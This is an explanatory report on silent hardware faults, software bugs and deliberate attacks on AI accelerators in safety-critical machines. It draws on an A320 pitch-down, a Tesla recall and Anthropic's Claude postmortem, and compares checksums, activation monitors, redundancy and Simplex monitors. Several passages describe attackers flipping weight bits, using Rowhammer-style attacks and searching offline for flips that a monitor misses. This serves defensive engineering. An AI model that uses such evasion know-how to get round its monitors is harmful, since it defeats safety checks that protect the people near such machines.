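On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the investigators' summary on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

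Suspicion fell on the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* explains that an A320 has two ELACs and three other flight-control computers, which check one another's calculations and outvote any computer whose result differs. Yet the nose stayed down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, indicate that the nose probably dropped while one ELAC was taking over from the other. The aircraft stayed under control, as fail-operational design requires, but the correction came too late to prevent injuries.

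On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its notice to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), identified a weakness in one type of ELAC hardware when it ran software version L104, but not earlier versions. Before the next flight, airlines had to revert to the previous version, L103+, which took about three hours. In the worst case, an uncommanded movement of the elevators could have overloaded the aircraft's structure.

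European and American regulators made the change compulsory the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 American aircraft of these types might need it. Most of the work was done quickly. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that, according to Airbus, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change.

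### How a software update can expose a hardware weakness

Airbus's explanation has a gap. Ryden and Dyer (2025) point out in *Expert comment* that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October. Levels at cruising height briefly reached almost ten times normal on 11 November, before airlines had removed L104. Normal radiation could still have caused a bit flip, because cosmic rays cause them every day without a solar flare. But if ordinary radiation was enough, the weakness was a danger on every flight, and forecasts of solar storms would have given little protection.

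In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the software engineer Dewi Daniels (2026) suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software itself had too little protection. He admits that this is a guess. The landing gear software he had worked on for the Airbus A380 did have such protection. It kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. If a new software version stores an important value only once, a bit flip that was previously harmless can cause a wrong command, even though the hardware has not changed.

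The same could happen to the truck. If an update added a running average of a person's distance and kept it in an unprotected register, the failure-rate calculation for the weight memory would still be correct, but it would leave out the new value.

Investigators have not officially established the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued in July, still calls an ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It allows airlines to install newer approved versions as well as L103+. The American investigators have sent other components from the aircraft to their makers for testing. Going back to L103+ let airlines resume normal service before the cause was known, but if those other components contributed to the incident, the older software will not fix them.

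### Short circuits in Tesla's car computers

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a reverse current that could short-circuit the car computer's board when the car powered up. The rear-view camera then stopped working, which breached a federal standard. The computer also runs the neural networks behind Tesla's driver assistance, although the report mentions neither AI nor driver assistance.

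Tesla noticed the problem on 21 November 2024, when replacements of car computers began to rise. Its engineers examined the battery supply, the age of the hardware and the software versions. They traced the short circuits to certain software releases running on certain hardware, and found that cold weather made the reverse current worse. Under the safety standards this was a systematic failure, because it could recur whenever the same software, hardware and temperature came together. A repair shop that saw only the burnt-out board might reasonably have recorded a random hardware failure. An average annual failure rate would have understated the rate on a cold morning.

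The recall covered 239,382 vehicles, and Tesla estimated that 2 per cent of them, about 4,800, had the defect. By 30 December, Tesla had received 887 warranty claims and knew of no collisions or injuries. The failure was easy to notice because the camera display went blank when the driver selected reverse. The driver could still use the mirrors and look over a shoulder, and the failure occurred at power-up, before the car was moving. A truck with the same defect would be safe if its brakes stayed on until the computer sent a valid message.

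From 18 December, Tesla sent an over-the-air update that changed the power-up sequence. The update could prevent a short circuit but not repair one, so the company also used data from the cars to find computers that had probably failed, and replaced them free of charge.

The news site Electrek says that the whole computer fails and that Tesla named only the camera because losing it violates the standard. If so, drivers also lost functions that the filing does not list. The case shows that a software fault can destroy a computer that runs AI, but not what happened to the neural networks in any particular car.

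### Wrong outputs from Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs and does not attribute any of them to a damaged chip.

| Cause | What went wrong | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
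| Server configuration | A faulty setting made unlikely words probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler | A hidden bug sometimes discarded the likeliest words | Confirmed in one model and suspected in two others | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, then a more exact calculation |

A compiler translates the program that runs Claude into instructions for Google's TPU chips. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, without knowing that it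 had also been hiding a second bug. Because of this bug, a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The second bug was hard to diagnose because it appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. It also changed with the operations that ran before or after it, or when engineers switched on debugging tools. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, so an engineer who saw only the symptoms could easily suspect an intermittent hardware fault. Running the same code on ordinary CPUs helped to distinguish the bug from such a fault, because the results there were correct.

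This affects the test proposed earlier for the truck, in which investigators rerun a recorded frame on healthy hardware. If the healthy chip is the same model and runs the same compiled program, it may repeat a compiler error, and the investigators would wrongly blame the network's training. They would need to run the frame on a different type of processor as well. Two identical accelerators checking each other in the truck would also miss such an error, because both would make it.

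Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints exposed the problem, but the company did not open an investigation until late August, and it corrected the routing error 30 days after introducing it. Nobody reads the output of the truck's detector the way users read Claude's answers, and the truck has only 1.5 seconds to start braking.

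### Why a case gives no failure rate

A case with an established cause proves that a failure path exists. Triton showed that attackers can reach a safety controller. The Tesla recall showed that approved hardware can fail under new software, and the compiler bug showed that a correct network can produce incorrect outputs.

None of these incidents gives a failure frequency, because calculating one requires the number of similar failures and the hours in which they could have occurred. Even when the hours are known, a single event gives only a very imprecise estimate. Suppose 6,000 A320s had each flown 1,000 hours with L104, or 6 million hours in total. One pitch-down in that time is a rate of 167 FIT, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 930 FIT. A rate at the bottom of that interval would be better than SIL 3 requires, while one at the top would only just meet SIL 2. The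 estimate is also biased, because nobody would have calculated it if the pitch-down had not happened. Fleet-wide records avoid that bias because they also include the machines that did not fail.

In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 also pitched down without a command, severely injuring many people. Ryden and Dyer call the JetBlue event "uncannily similar". The exact cause of the Qantas upset remains unknown, but radiation is one possibility. Because the causes are uncertain, a count of airliner upsets due to radiation could include both flights, one or neither.

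### Faults and attacks that nobody reports

Silent faults are the least likely to appear in any list of incidents. If a flipped bit makes the truck fail to detect a worker who steps aside in time, nobody may know that a fault occurred. If the truck hits her, a restart may reload the correct weights and remove the evidence before an investigator arrives. The A320 had flight recorders and a national agency to examine them, yet eight months later the European regulator could still name only a possible contributing factor. Even when a system records bit flips, the records rarely help outsiders. Daniels's landing-gear software saved a count of corrupted values in permanent memory, yet he can only suspect that such errors are common at cruising altitude.

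What a company publishes also depends on what it is required to publish. Tesla's short circuits appear in a public file because they breached a legal standard for rear-view cameras. A computer failure that breached no such standard might have stayed in the warranty records. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not usually share this much technical detail about its systems. Incident-reporting rules, covered in a later section, can make more failures public, but only those that someone has noticed.

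Attacks may also stay hidden because both the attacker and the victim want secrecy. The Saudi refinery's owner has never identified itself, and Jeffries and colleagues presume that non-disclosure agreements explain why so little is known of its response. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that the same attackers had broken into a second critical facility, but did not name it. Triton came to light because it malfunctioned. Had it worked as the indictment alleges it was meant to, the controllers would have appeared normal until the refinery needed them, and an explosion might have destroyed much of the evidence.

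## How well faults and tampering are detected

Silent failures go unreported because nothing on the machine checks for them. A check compares something inside the machine with what it should be, such as stored data with a fingerprint made earlier, or one calculation with another. In the earlier warehouse truck example, a check prevents harm only if it works within about 1.5 seconds, the time the truck had to start braking. It must also raise very few false alarms, because each one stops the truck.

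### Checks on stored weights

Error-correcting memory checks its data at every read, so it detects an error as soon as the chip uses the data. It misses wrong calculations, some triple bit flips and data that an attacker writes through the normal route. In a comparison in *SANAI*, the memory's extra bits made the stored network 11 per cent larger.

*SANAI* avoids that overhead by scrambling the check bits with a secret key and hiding them in the lowest bits of the weights, where they barely affect the output. A small circuit checks each block of 16 weights on its way to the multipliers. It detects every single-bit flip and adds 0.41 per cent to the accelerator's area, without delaying the multipliers.

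The circuit raises an alarm and leaves any repair to software. Valid blocks differ in at least five bits, so a circuit that only detects errors can catch any four flips. A circuit that also repaired errors could handle only two flips, and in tests it silently made the wrong repair in 44 to 47 per cent of blocks with more than two. Detection alone is therefore the better choice for a truck that can stop safely. The key gives limited protection, because five or more flips in the right pattern can turn one valid block into another, whatever the key.

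A cryptographic hash is much harder to fool. The truck can hash its weights and compare the result with the hash the maker calculated when it approved the network. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, uses a four-byte hash for each layer of weights. A random change to a layer has about one chance in 4.3 billion of leaving its hash unaltered. But an attacker with a copy of the weights could try billions of changes on another computer until one produced the same hash, so the truck would need a longer hash, such as 32 bytes.

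Hashing is slow because the processor has to read every weight. Suppose the truck's safety processor can hash 200 megabytes a second, so one pass through the 100 megabytes of weights takes half a second. If a weight changes just after the processor has read it, the change stays undetected until the end of the next pass, almost a second later. That leaves about half a second to start braking. Because of attacks like GPUBreach, the truck would also have to hash the program that uses the weights.

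### Duplicate computation

The most general check on a calculation is to do it twice and compare the results. If two chips work in parallel, the truck can compare their answers at the end of each frame, every 0.05 seconds. However, duplicate computation added 62.5 per cent to the running time on average in tests reported in *FT-Transformer* (2025).

Spare processor cores can check for data corruption. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a system called Orthrus, which detected 87 per cent of injected corruptions with one core dedicated to checking and 96 per cent with four. A truck maker would also need to know how quickly each corruption was detected.

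Comparing two runs on the same chip misses any defect that always produces the same wrong answer. However, *ITHICA* (2026) found on real defective processors that the most harmful defects produce inconsistent errors, so repeating single instructions within one program can expose them. Using a different chip for each run would also catch many consistent defects, but runs that use the same weights or compiled program would still share any errors in the weights or program.

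### A matrix checksum worked through

Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose matrix A holds values from the image and matrix B holds weights:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| AB | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The columns of AB should add up to 62 and 72. The chip can predict these sums without using AB. It adds the two rows of A to get 4 and 6, then multiplies by B:

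4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a fault turns the 22 into 30, the second column adds up to 80 instead of the predicted 72. Row sums work the same way. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of AB should add up to 41 and 93, but the first now adds up to 49. The error must therefore be 8, in the first row and second column. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications, but predicting the column sums takes about a million.

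Now suppose that the calculation is correct, but a bit flip in memory has already changed the 6 in B to 14. The product becomes 19, 30 in the first row and 43, 74 in the second, so its columns add up to 62 and 104. The prediction also uses the damaged B, so it gives 4 × 14 + 6 × 8 = 104 for the second column, and the check passes. *GCN-ABFT* (2024) therefore assumes that another mechanism protects the memory.

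The truck can close this gap with a trusted reference made earlier. If the maker calculated the row sums of B, 11 and 15, when it approved the network, the truck still predicts 41 and 93 for the product. The damaged product gives 49 and 117, so the check detects the damage. The reference must be updated whenever the weights change. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) describes a bug in which the program paired new weights with stored sums from old ones, which corrupted every check. A truck with that bug would not move after an update.

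### Errors that cancel out

Several errors can cancel out and go undetected. If the product above becomes 11, 30 in the first row and 51, 42 in the second, every entry is wrong by 8, but all the row and column sums are still correct. Random faults will rarely produce this pattern, but an attacker with enough control could.

Giving the columns different weights exposes errors that cancel in a plain sum. If the program doubles the second column before adding, the first row should give 19 + 44 = 63 but gives 11 + 60 = 71. Napolean and colleagues choose these weights at random after the multiplication has finished, so neither a fault nor an attacker can match them in advance. Their check detected all 560 error patterns they injected, including rectangles. An older scheme, which keeps only the remainder after dividing each sum by 239, caught every single-bit error but missed all 80 patterns in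 which the errors added up to a multiple of 239.

The random check is slow relative to the multiplication when matrices are small. It took three times as long as the multiplication for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, about half as long for 16,384 and 11 per cent as long for 65,536. An ordinary checksum built into the multiplication added no measurable overhead. The random check would probably be relatively slow for the truck's small network, so the ordinary checksum with a trusted reference suits it better against random faults.

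### Rounding and false alarms

The two sums agree exactly for integers, like those in the truck's network, unless something has gone wrong. Floating-point rounding makes them differ slightly even on sound hardware, so an engineer has to choose how large a difference counts as an error.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured these differences in about 80 million rows of error-free results in a 16-bit format, then set a threshold intended to give one false alarm per million multiplications. At that threshold, the check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, or 76 per cent, short of the 90 per cent target set before the experiment. It caught none of 600 cases in which the lowest fraction bits flipped. The missed fraction errors were small and many would be harmless, but the missed exponent errors are more concerning.

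If the truck's network used this format and needed 50 multiplications per frame, it would perform 1,000 a second. At one false alarm per million multiplications, the truck would stop for no reason about every 17 minutes. Limiting false stops to one per truck in a 5,000-hour year would require a rate of one in 18 billion. That would mean raising the threshold, so the check would miss more errors.

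Khosla flipped bits in finished results on one type of GPU, and real defects may be harder to catch. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, ran checksums on 15 computers that had failed tests for silent corruption, and the checksums flagged errors frequently on only one. Some of the other machines may have made few errors during the test, so this result does not mean that checksums miss 14 defects out of 15. Ma and colleagues suggest that the checks may have reduced the load that triggers the defects, that many errors were too small to exceed the threshold, or that they arose outside the multiplications. A better threshold would not help in the last case.

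### Limits on activation values

A simpler check records the range of values that each layer produces on test images, then flags or limits any later value outside that range. If a layer normally produces values up to 20, a value of 1,000 is suspect. The check acts as soon as the layer finishes. In *FT-Transformer*, a selective version of this check added 14.3 per cent to the running time, while checksums on another part of the calculation added 10.5 per cent.

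The check misses any wrong value within the normal range, such as a person's score that a bit flip lowers from 0.8 to 0.4. The simulated GPU faults described earlier seldom produced infinities or invalid numbers. The check is also less useful for the truck, where the 8-bit format already limits how large a value can get.

### BARE-AI and the pattern of activations

Many small changes can add up to an unusual pattern even when each value looks normal. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) measures each layer's activations, including the share near zero and how spread out they are. A detector trained on normal and attacked networks then flags suspicious patterns.

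The tests covered random bit flips, searches for the most damaging bits, and attacks that reverse the signs of large weights. Detection accuracy reached 98 per cent for vision models and ranged from 74 to 95 per cent for language models. The table shows accuracy by type of flip.

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% |
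| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| One at random | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| Eight at random | 97.4% | 2.9% |

Rahaman and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew which measurements the monitor used and chose bits to flip and input images that would keep those measurements looking normal. Accuracy was still at least 93.8 per cent. However, an attacker with a copy of the monitor could try many sets of flips in advance and use one that goes undetected, although this is harder because the monitor's threshold varies between devices. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could not alter the monitor.

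The false alarms are a serious problem for the truck. It processes 72,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 4 per cent per frame would cause 2,880 false alarms an hour. If the truck stopped only after five alarms in a row, and frames were independent, it would make one false stop every 136 hours. Waiting for five alarms would delay detection by at least a quarter of a second, which is acceptable for the truck. But neighbouring frames resemble one another, so an unusual scene, such as an aisle with the lights off, could trigger five alarms almost as easily as one. Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of such ordinary changes to future work.

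Estimates put the monitoring hardware's overhead at less than 3 per cent for energy use, less than 4 per cent for chip area and about 10 per cent for the time per image. Using only 20 measurements would reduce the added time to about 6 per cent, with an accuracy of 93.6 per cent. These estimates are for a small detector on a chip, whereas the detection results come from a larger one running in software. The network's loss, which measures its error against known correct answers, ranked among the most informative measurements. A truck in service has no such answers, so detection rates could be lower there.

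### Deadline monitors

A deadline monitor is a separate timer that triggers a stop unless a new result arrives in time. It adds very little overhead and acts as soon as the deadline passes. It catches crashes, hangs, and correct answers that arrive too late.

Swami (2026), in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, ran the same image classifier on the GPU and on the main processor of one small NVIDIA computer while other programs kept it busy. On the GPU, 99 per cent of results arrived within 10.9 milliseconds. On the main processor, the equivalent figure was 165.1 milliseconds, long enough for the truck to travel 33 centimetres, and even the average of 104 milliseconds missed the 100-millisecond deadline. The outputs stayed almost unchanged in both cases, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference in timing.

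A timer cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time, such as the repeated "bird" answers in the radiation test. The monitor should also check the frame number, or a computer that keeps resending an old result will pass the timing check.

### Periodic tests and Meta's three fleet tools

Self-tests run a calculation with a known answer, which can reveal a defective chip before it corrupts a real result. *Proactive Runtime Detection of Aging-Related Silent Data Corruptions* (2025) describes tests for ageing circuits that are built into ordinary programs and slow them by 0.8 per cent on average. Such tests detect only defects that appear with the chosen inputs and under the conditions at the time of the test.

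Meta uses three tools to find defective hardware in its data centres.

| Tool | How it works | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fleetscanner | Tests machines during maintenance | Covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days |
| Ripple | Runs very short tests alongside normal work | Covers the fleet in days |
| Hardware Sentinel | Looks for processor cores with unusual patterns of program errors | Needs no scheduled tests |

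The tools find different defects. According to an earlier account from Meta (2022), Fleetscanner and Ripple could both find 70 per cent of the faulty processors, but Ripple took about 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. Fleetscanner alone found another 23 per cent, probably because its tests run for minutes rather than fractions of a second. Ripple alone found the remaining 7 per cent. In Meta's comparison, Hardware Sentinel outperformed the testing-based methods by 41 per cent, but it can detect a defect only if the defect causes program errors that the operating system can record.

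Google's experience also supports using a mixture of detection methods. For the server type whose tests before deployment caught 12 per cent of the defective machines, Mitra and colleagues report that later tests caught 29 per cent, analysis of crashes and other suspicious events 49 per cent, and checks in users' software 10 per cent. Each method could find only the defects that earlier ones had missed, so these percentages cannot be used to rank the methods.

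None of these tools could stop the truck in time. Forty-five days is 2.6 million times as long as the 1.5 seconds the truck has to start braking. Fleet tests limit how long a defective chip stays in service, but a braking function needs checks on every or nearly every frame. The truck could combine the two ideas by processing a stored picture of a person once a second, which would use one frame in 20. If the detector had failed and always reported an empty aisle, this test would reveal the fault within about a second. It would probably not expose the jacket-colour attack described earlier.

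### Telling a fault from an attack

An alarm shows that something is wrong but seldom shows why. Four kinds of evidence can help.

| Evidence | Particle strike | Defective part | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of errors | Scattered | The same circuit or memory cell | Often in the most influential weights |
| Repetition | Usually stops after a reload or restart | Returns on the same chip | Returns with the same program, or on several trucks |
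| Corrected memory errors | One at a time | Repeated errors at one address | A sudden burst |
| Security logs | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | Perhaps a new program, login or setting |

The location of bit flips can help distinguish tampering from random faults, because random flips are no more likely to hit important bits than others. A random flip in an 8-bit weight hits the top bit one time in eight, so three flips all hit top bits only one time in 512. Targeted flips also tend to cluster, because the most sensitive weights lie close together in a few layers. In *SANAI*, attacks with 500 chosen flips put more errors than the error-correcting code could correct into 9 to 49 blocks of neighbouring weights. When a secret key was used to scatter neighbouring weights among different blocks, no block exceeded that limit in five of six tests. Location is limited as evidence because an attacker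 can add harmless flips to disguise the pattern, and Rowhammer flips occur wherever the memory is weak.

Repeated errors suggest a defective chip rather than a particle strike. Engineers can move the suspect program to another chip and see whether the error recurs there. If the same error appears on many trucks just after an update, a bad file is much more likely than worn hardware. The file could be the work of an attacker or, as in the Tesla and Anthropic cases, an honest mistake.

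A burst of corrected memory errors can give an early warning. At one natural flip per truck every 12,500 hours, two independent flips in the same truck within an hour should occur only about once every six years across the whole fleet of 10,000 trucks. An attack like GPUThor could cause far more such pairs. However, failing memory also produces bursts, and Rowhammer can flip the same weak cell repeatedly. A useful test is to remove every program except the maker's own. If the errors continue, the memory is probably failing.

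Security logs can link an error to a cause, such as a maintenance laptop that connected ten minutes earlier or a setting that turned off memory protection. An attacker who controls the truck's computer can delete such entries, so the truck should send a copy of each entry elsewhere as soon as it records it. Even then, a log that shows no sign of an attack is weak evidence that none took place.

### Why the first response should not wait

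Collecting this evidence takes far longer than the truck takes to reach the person in the example. Mitra and colleagues report that diagnosing a defective chip takes many engineers several months and often fails. An error can also take billions of clock cycles to cause visible trouble, which is several seconds on a chip running at one billion cycles a second. Even a ten-second automatic diagnosis would be too slow, because the truck would travel 20 metres in that time and the person is 5 metres away.

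The truck can stop without identifying the cause, because braking is the right first response to a particle strike, a worn circuit or an attack, and a false alarm only causes a delay. The cause matters afterwards, because restarting the truck may clear an error caused by a particle strike, but it may also erase the evidence of an attack or start the malicious program again. Once the truck has stopped, its computer should therefore save the suspect weights, error records and logs before anyone restarts it.

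A single alarm can be enough reason to apply a truck's brake, but withdrawing the truck from service can wait for stronger evidence. Napolean and colleagues recommend that operators quarantine a device only after repeated events, because a fault in the checking circuit can itself raise an alarm.

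## How a failure is contained before it causes harm

An alarm does not prevent harm unless the truck also stops in time. The truck has to detect the fault, confirm it, switch to a fallback and brake to a stop, all within the fault-tolerant time interval.

### A budget of half a second

In earlier examples the truck drove at 2 metres per second towards a person 5 metres ahead. Suppose it now passes a packing station at 0.5 metres per second, with a woman standing 25 centimetres in front of it. It would reach her in 500 milliseconds. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a truck that needs 2 metres to stop at the higher speed needs 12.5 centimetres at the lower one. It would cover that distance in 250 milliseconds if it didn't slow down, so braking takes up half of the 500 milliseconds.

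| Step | Time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on a frame | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Confirm the fault | 100 ms | 150 ms |
| Switch to the fallback | 50 ms | 200 ms |
| Brake | 250 ms | 450 ms |
| Spare | 50 ms | 500 ms |

At 20 frames a second, the truck can confirm a fault over two more frames. If the maker required five instead, to reduce false stops, confirmation would take 250 milliseconds and the total would rise to 600. The truck would start braking 5 centimetres too late and hit the woman at about 0.3 metres per second. Slowing to 0.4 metres per second would allow the longer check, because the truck would then take 625 milliseconds to reach her and need only 550.

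Response times vary widely in real systems. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) allows about 350 milliseconds from camera exposure to a driving plan, which would leave the truck too little time to brake. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-channel person detector for robots that took at most 58 milliseconds from camera to safety output. It detected a hung AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38, but took 2,010 to detect a sensor fault because the designers set a two-second threshold to filter out brief disturbances. That delay is four times the truck's whole interval, so the other channel would have to stop the machine in the meantime, and it could do so only if its own camera still worked.

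A deadline monitor that reacts only after the deadline has passed also uses up part of the time budget. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists detecting a missed deadline early, while the task is still running, among the requirements for self-driving systems.

### Two channels or three

The simplest form of redundancy is to run two channels and compare their outputs. If they disagree, the comparison does not show which is wrong, so the truck has to stop or repeat the calculation. With three channels and a majority vote, the truck can keep operating after one fails. If each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a person, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least two miss the person is about three in a million.

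The vote protects only against faults that the channels do not share, so an altered weights file defeats three identical channels as easily as two. Using different networks on different chips makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to defeat at least two of them. But different networks disagree even when nothing is broken. They might give the same worker scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, so the vote would have to be on whether to brake, and the truck could not treat every difference in scores as a fault.

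### Safe-NEureka and its 100,000 faults

*Safe-NEureka*, the satellite accelerator mentioned earlier, puts two channels inside one chip. In its protected mode, the two halves of its grid of calculating units do the same work one clock cycle apart. The chip compares their results before writing them to memory, and if they differ, it repeats that small block of the calculation. The delay helps protect against a disturbance that hits both halves at once. The control circuit is small but affects every unit, so the designers built three copies of it and added a vote between them.

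Researchers injected 100,000 single, brief faults into a gate-level model of each of two types of network layer. Without protection, between 6.5 and 7.6 per cent of the faults produced a wrong result. With protection, about 0.20 to 0.25 per cent did, a reduction of roughly 96 per cent. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voting and error-correction circuits that provide the protection.

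| Cost compared with the original accelerator | Protected mode | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | +15% | +15% |
| Throughput | −48% | −5% |
| Energy efficiency | −53% | −11% |

The design adds little chip area because it reuses calculating units that the chip already had, but calculations run more slowly. The slowdown would matter little for a small network. In simulation, a network that detects whether a picture contains a person took 5.2 milliseconds in protected mode, well within the truck's limit of 50. Repeating a block takes a few hundred clock cycles, or about a microsecond, so recovery adds almost no time.

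In the earlier failure-rate example, checks on the accelerator's logic detected 90 per cent of dangerous faults and left 5 FIT undetected. Reducing the full 50 FIT by 96 per cent would leave 2 FIT, if the faults were brief like those in the test. A stuck wire would make the chip's two halves disagree on every attempt, and the chip would keep retrying until a separate timer stopped the truck. The design sends the same weights to both halves, so comparing their results cannot reveal altered weights.

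### Protecting the most vulnerable parts

Some chips contain a small area of memory that is more reliable than the rest. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of area, which NVIDIA's Orin chip provides as "safety islands" with about 6 megabytes of memory. The truck's model weights alone take up 100 megabytes, so a designer has to choose what to store in the more reliable area.

*SAVE* sorts the bits of each value by what would happen if they flipped. Some flips do not affect the result. Others push a value outside its possible range, where a quick test finds them. For example, the sigmoid function never gives a negative output, so its sign bit must be 0. Flips in the remaining bits could silently corrupt the answer, so *SAVE* gives priority for the reliable memory to the calculations that involve the most of these bits. The weights stay in ordinary memory, and the main processor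 compares them with its own copy while the GPU works on the next layer. If it finds a difference, the network restarts from the faulty layer.

In simulations, protected networks kept their accuracy with up to 4,096 flipped bits, whereas three consecutive flips reduced an unprotected network's accuracy to below 5 per cent. The protection added less than 9 per cent to the running time in the main tests, and 10 to 15 per cent for one network at lower precisions, including the 8-bit format that the truck uses. Zheng and colleagues also checked their sorting against every weight bit in a small image classifier, about 374 million, and found that it never labelled a harmful bit harmless.

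These results depend on the strong assumption that the main processor's copy, the GPU's registers and caches, and the 6 megabytes are all free of bit flips. An attacker who controls the main processor could also change both copies of the weights. *SAVE* is most useful on a chip without ECC. Once ECC is on, wrong arithmetic is a larger risk than memory errors in the truck example, and *SAVE* does little about it.

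*RAPID-DNN* changes how a network's layers are divided between two different accelerators, without altering the network or the hardware. It injects faults layer by layer to find the two or three most sensitive layers, then searches for a division that balances accuracy under faults against speed and energy use. With a 10 per cent chance of a bit flip in each value, average accuracy across five networks rose from 47.5 to 57.3 per cent, while running time increased by 2.4 per cent and energy use by 3.3 per cent.

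That improvement takes few resources, but a network with 57 per cent accuracy still can't be trusted to detect people. At a fault rate of 1 per cent, the gain was at most 1.3 percentage points, and natural rates are far lower. The paper's threat model also excludes attackers and permanent hardware failures. The method can reduce the damage, but the truck would still need another mechanism to stop it.

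### A simple monitor with the power to brake

Another approach leaves the network unprotected and limits what it can do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system with a high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that determines when to switch between them. The safe controller may simply stop the machine. *Perception Simplex* (2022) applied this idea to obstacles that a car's neural network misses.

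Its monitor uses lidar and conventional geometry. Engineers can prove that it will detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever:

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 10 centimetres, the monitor would be certain to detect a 20-centimetre object at 5 metres. The vehicle's top speed then has to be low enough for it to stop within 5 metres. Nobody can derive a comparable guarantee from the weights of a large neural network.

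In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitor in a driving simulator. They replayed commands recorded on an empty road, so that the car behaved as if its network had missed a parked obstacle. The car crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and always stopped in time with it. However, the original monitor could stop the car needlessly when the obstacle was in the next lane. A new version used the network's lane detection to determine which obstacles mattered, and the car slowed down and completed the route.

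Bansal and colleagues set out when a monitor can safely use the output of the network it guards. It can use lane detection, because obstacle detection does not depend on it. It should not use the output of an earlier processing step that feeds obstacle detection, because one fault there could blind both the network and the monitor. Their analysis traces the flow of data between functions, but a hardware fault or an attack could still corrupt lane and obstacle detection together if both run on one accelerator.

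The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. It therefore doesn't cover a person stepping into the truck's path, which is the case the truck's safety function most needs to handle.

### Random faults and common attacks

The table compares the designs when a random fault hits one part and when an attacker corrupts every identical part in the same way.

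| Design | One random fault | The same attack on all identical parts |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical channels, compared | The truck stops or retries | Both give the same wrong answer |
| Three identical channels with a vote | The truck keeps working | All three agree on the wrong answer |
| Three different networks on different chips | The truck usually keeps working | The attacker needs a method that defeats at least two |
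| Simple monitor with its own sensor and processor | The monitor brakes for an obstacle that the network misses | The monitor still works unless the attacker also deceives it |
| Protected processor area | The most important calculations survive | It holds only if outside software cannot change its contents |

The last two designs work well together. A protected area cannot correct a missed detection by itself, but it is a good place to run the monitor and the brake logic. Keeping them off the network's main computer also protects them from attacks like GPUBreach. Even a separate lidar monitor can be fooled, as the experiments that hid a pedestrian from lidar showed, but an attacker would have to fool this different kind of sensor and corrupt the network at the same moment.

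### The dispute over simple guards

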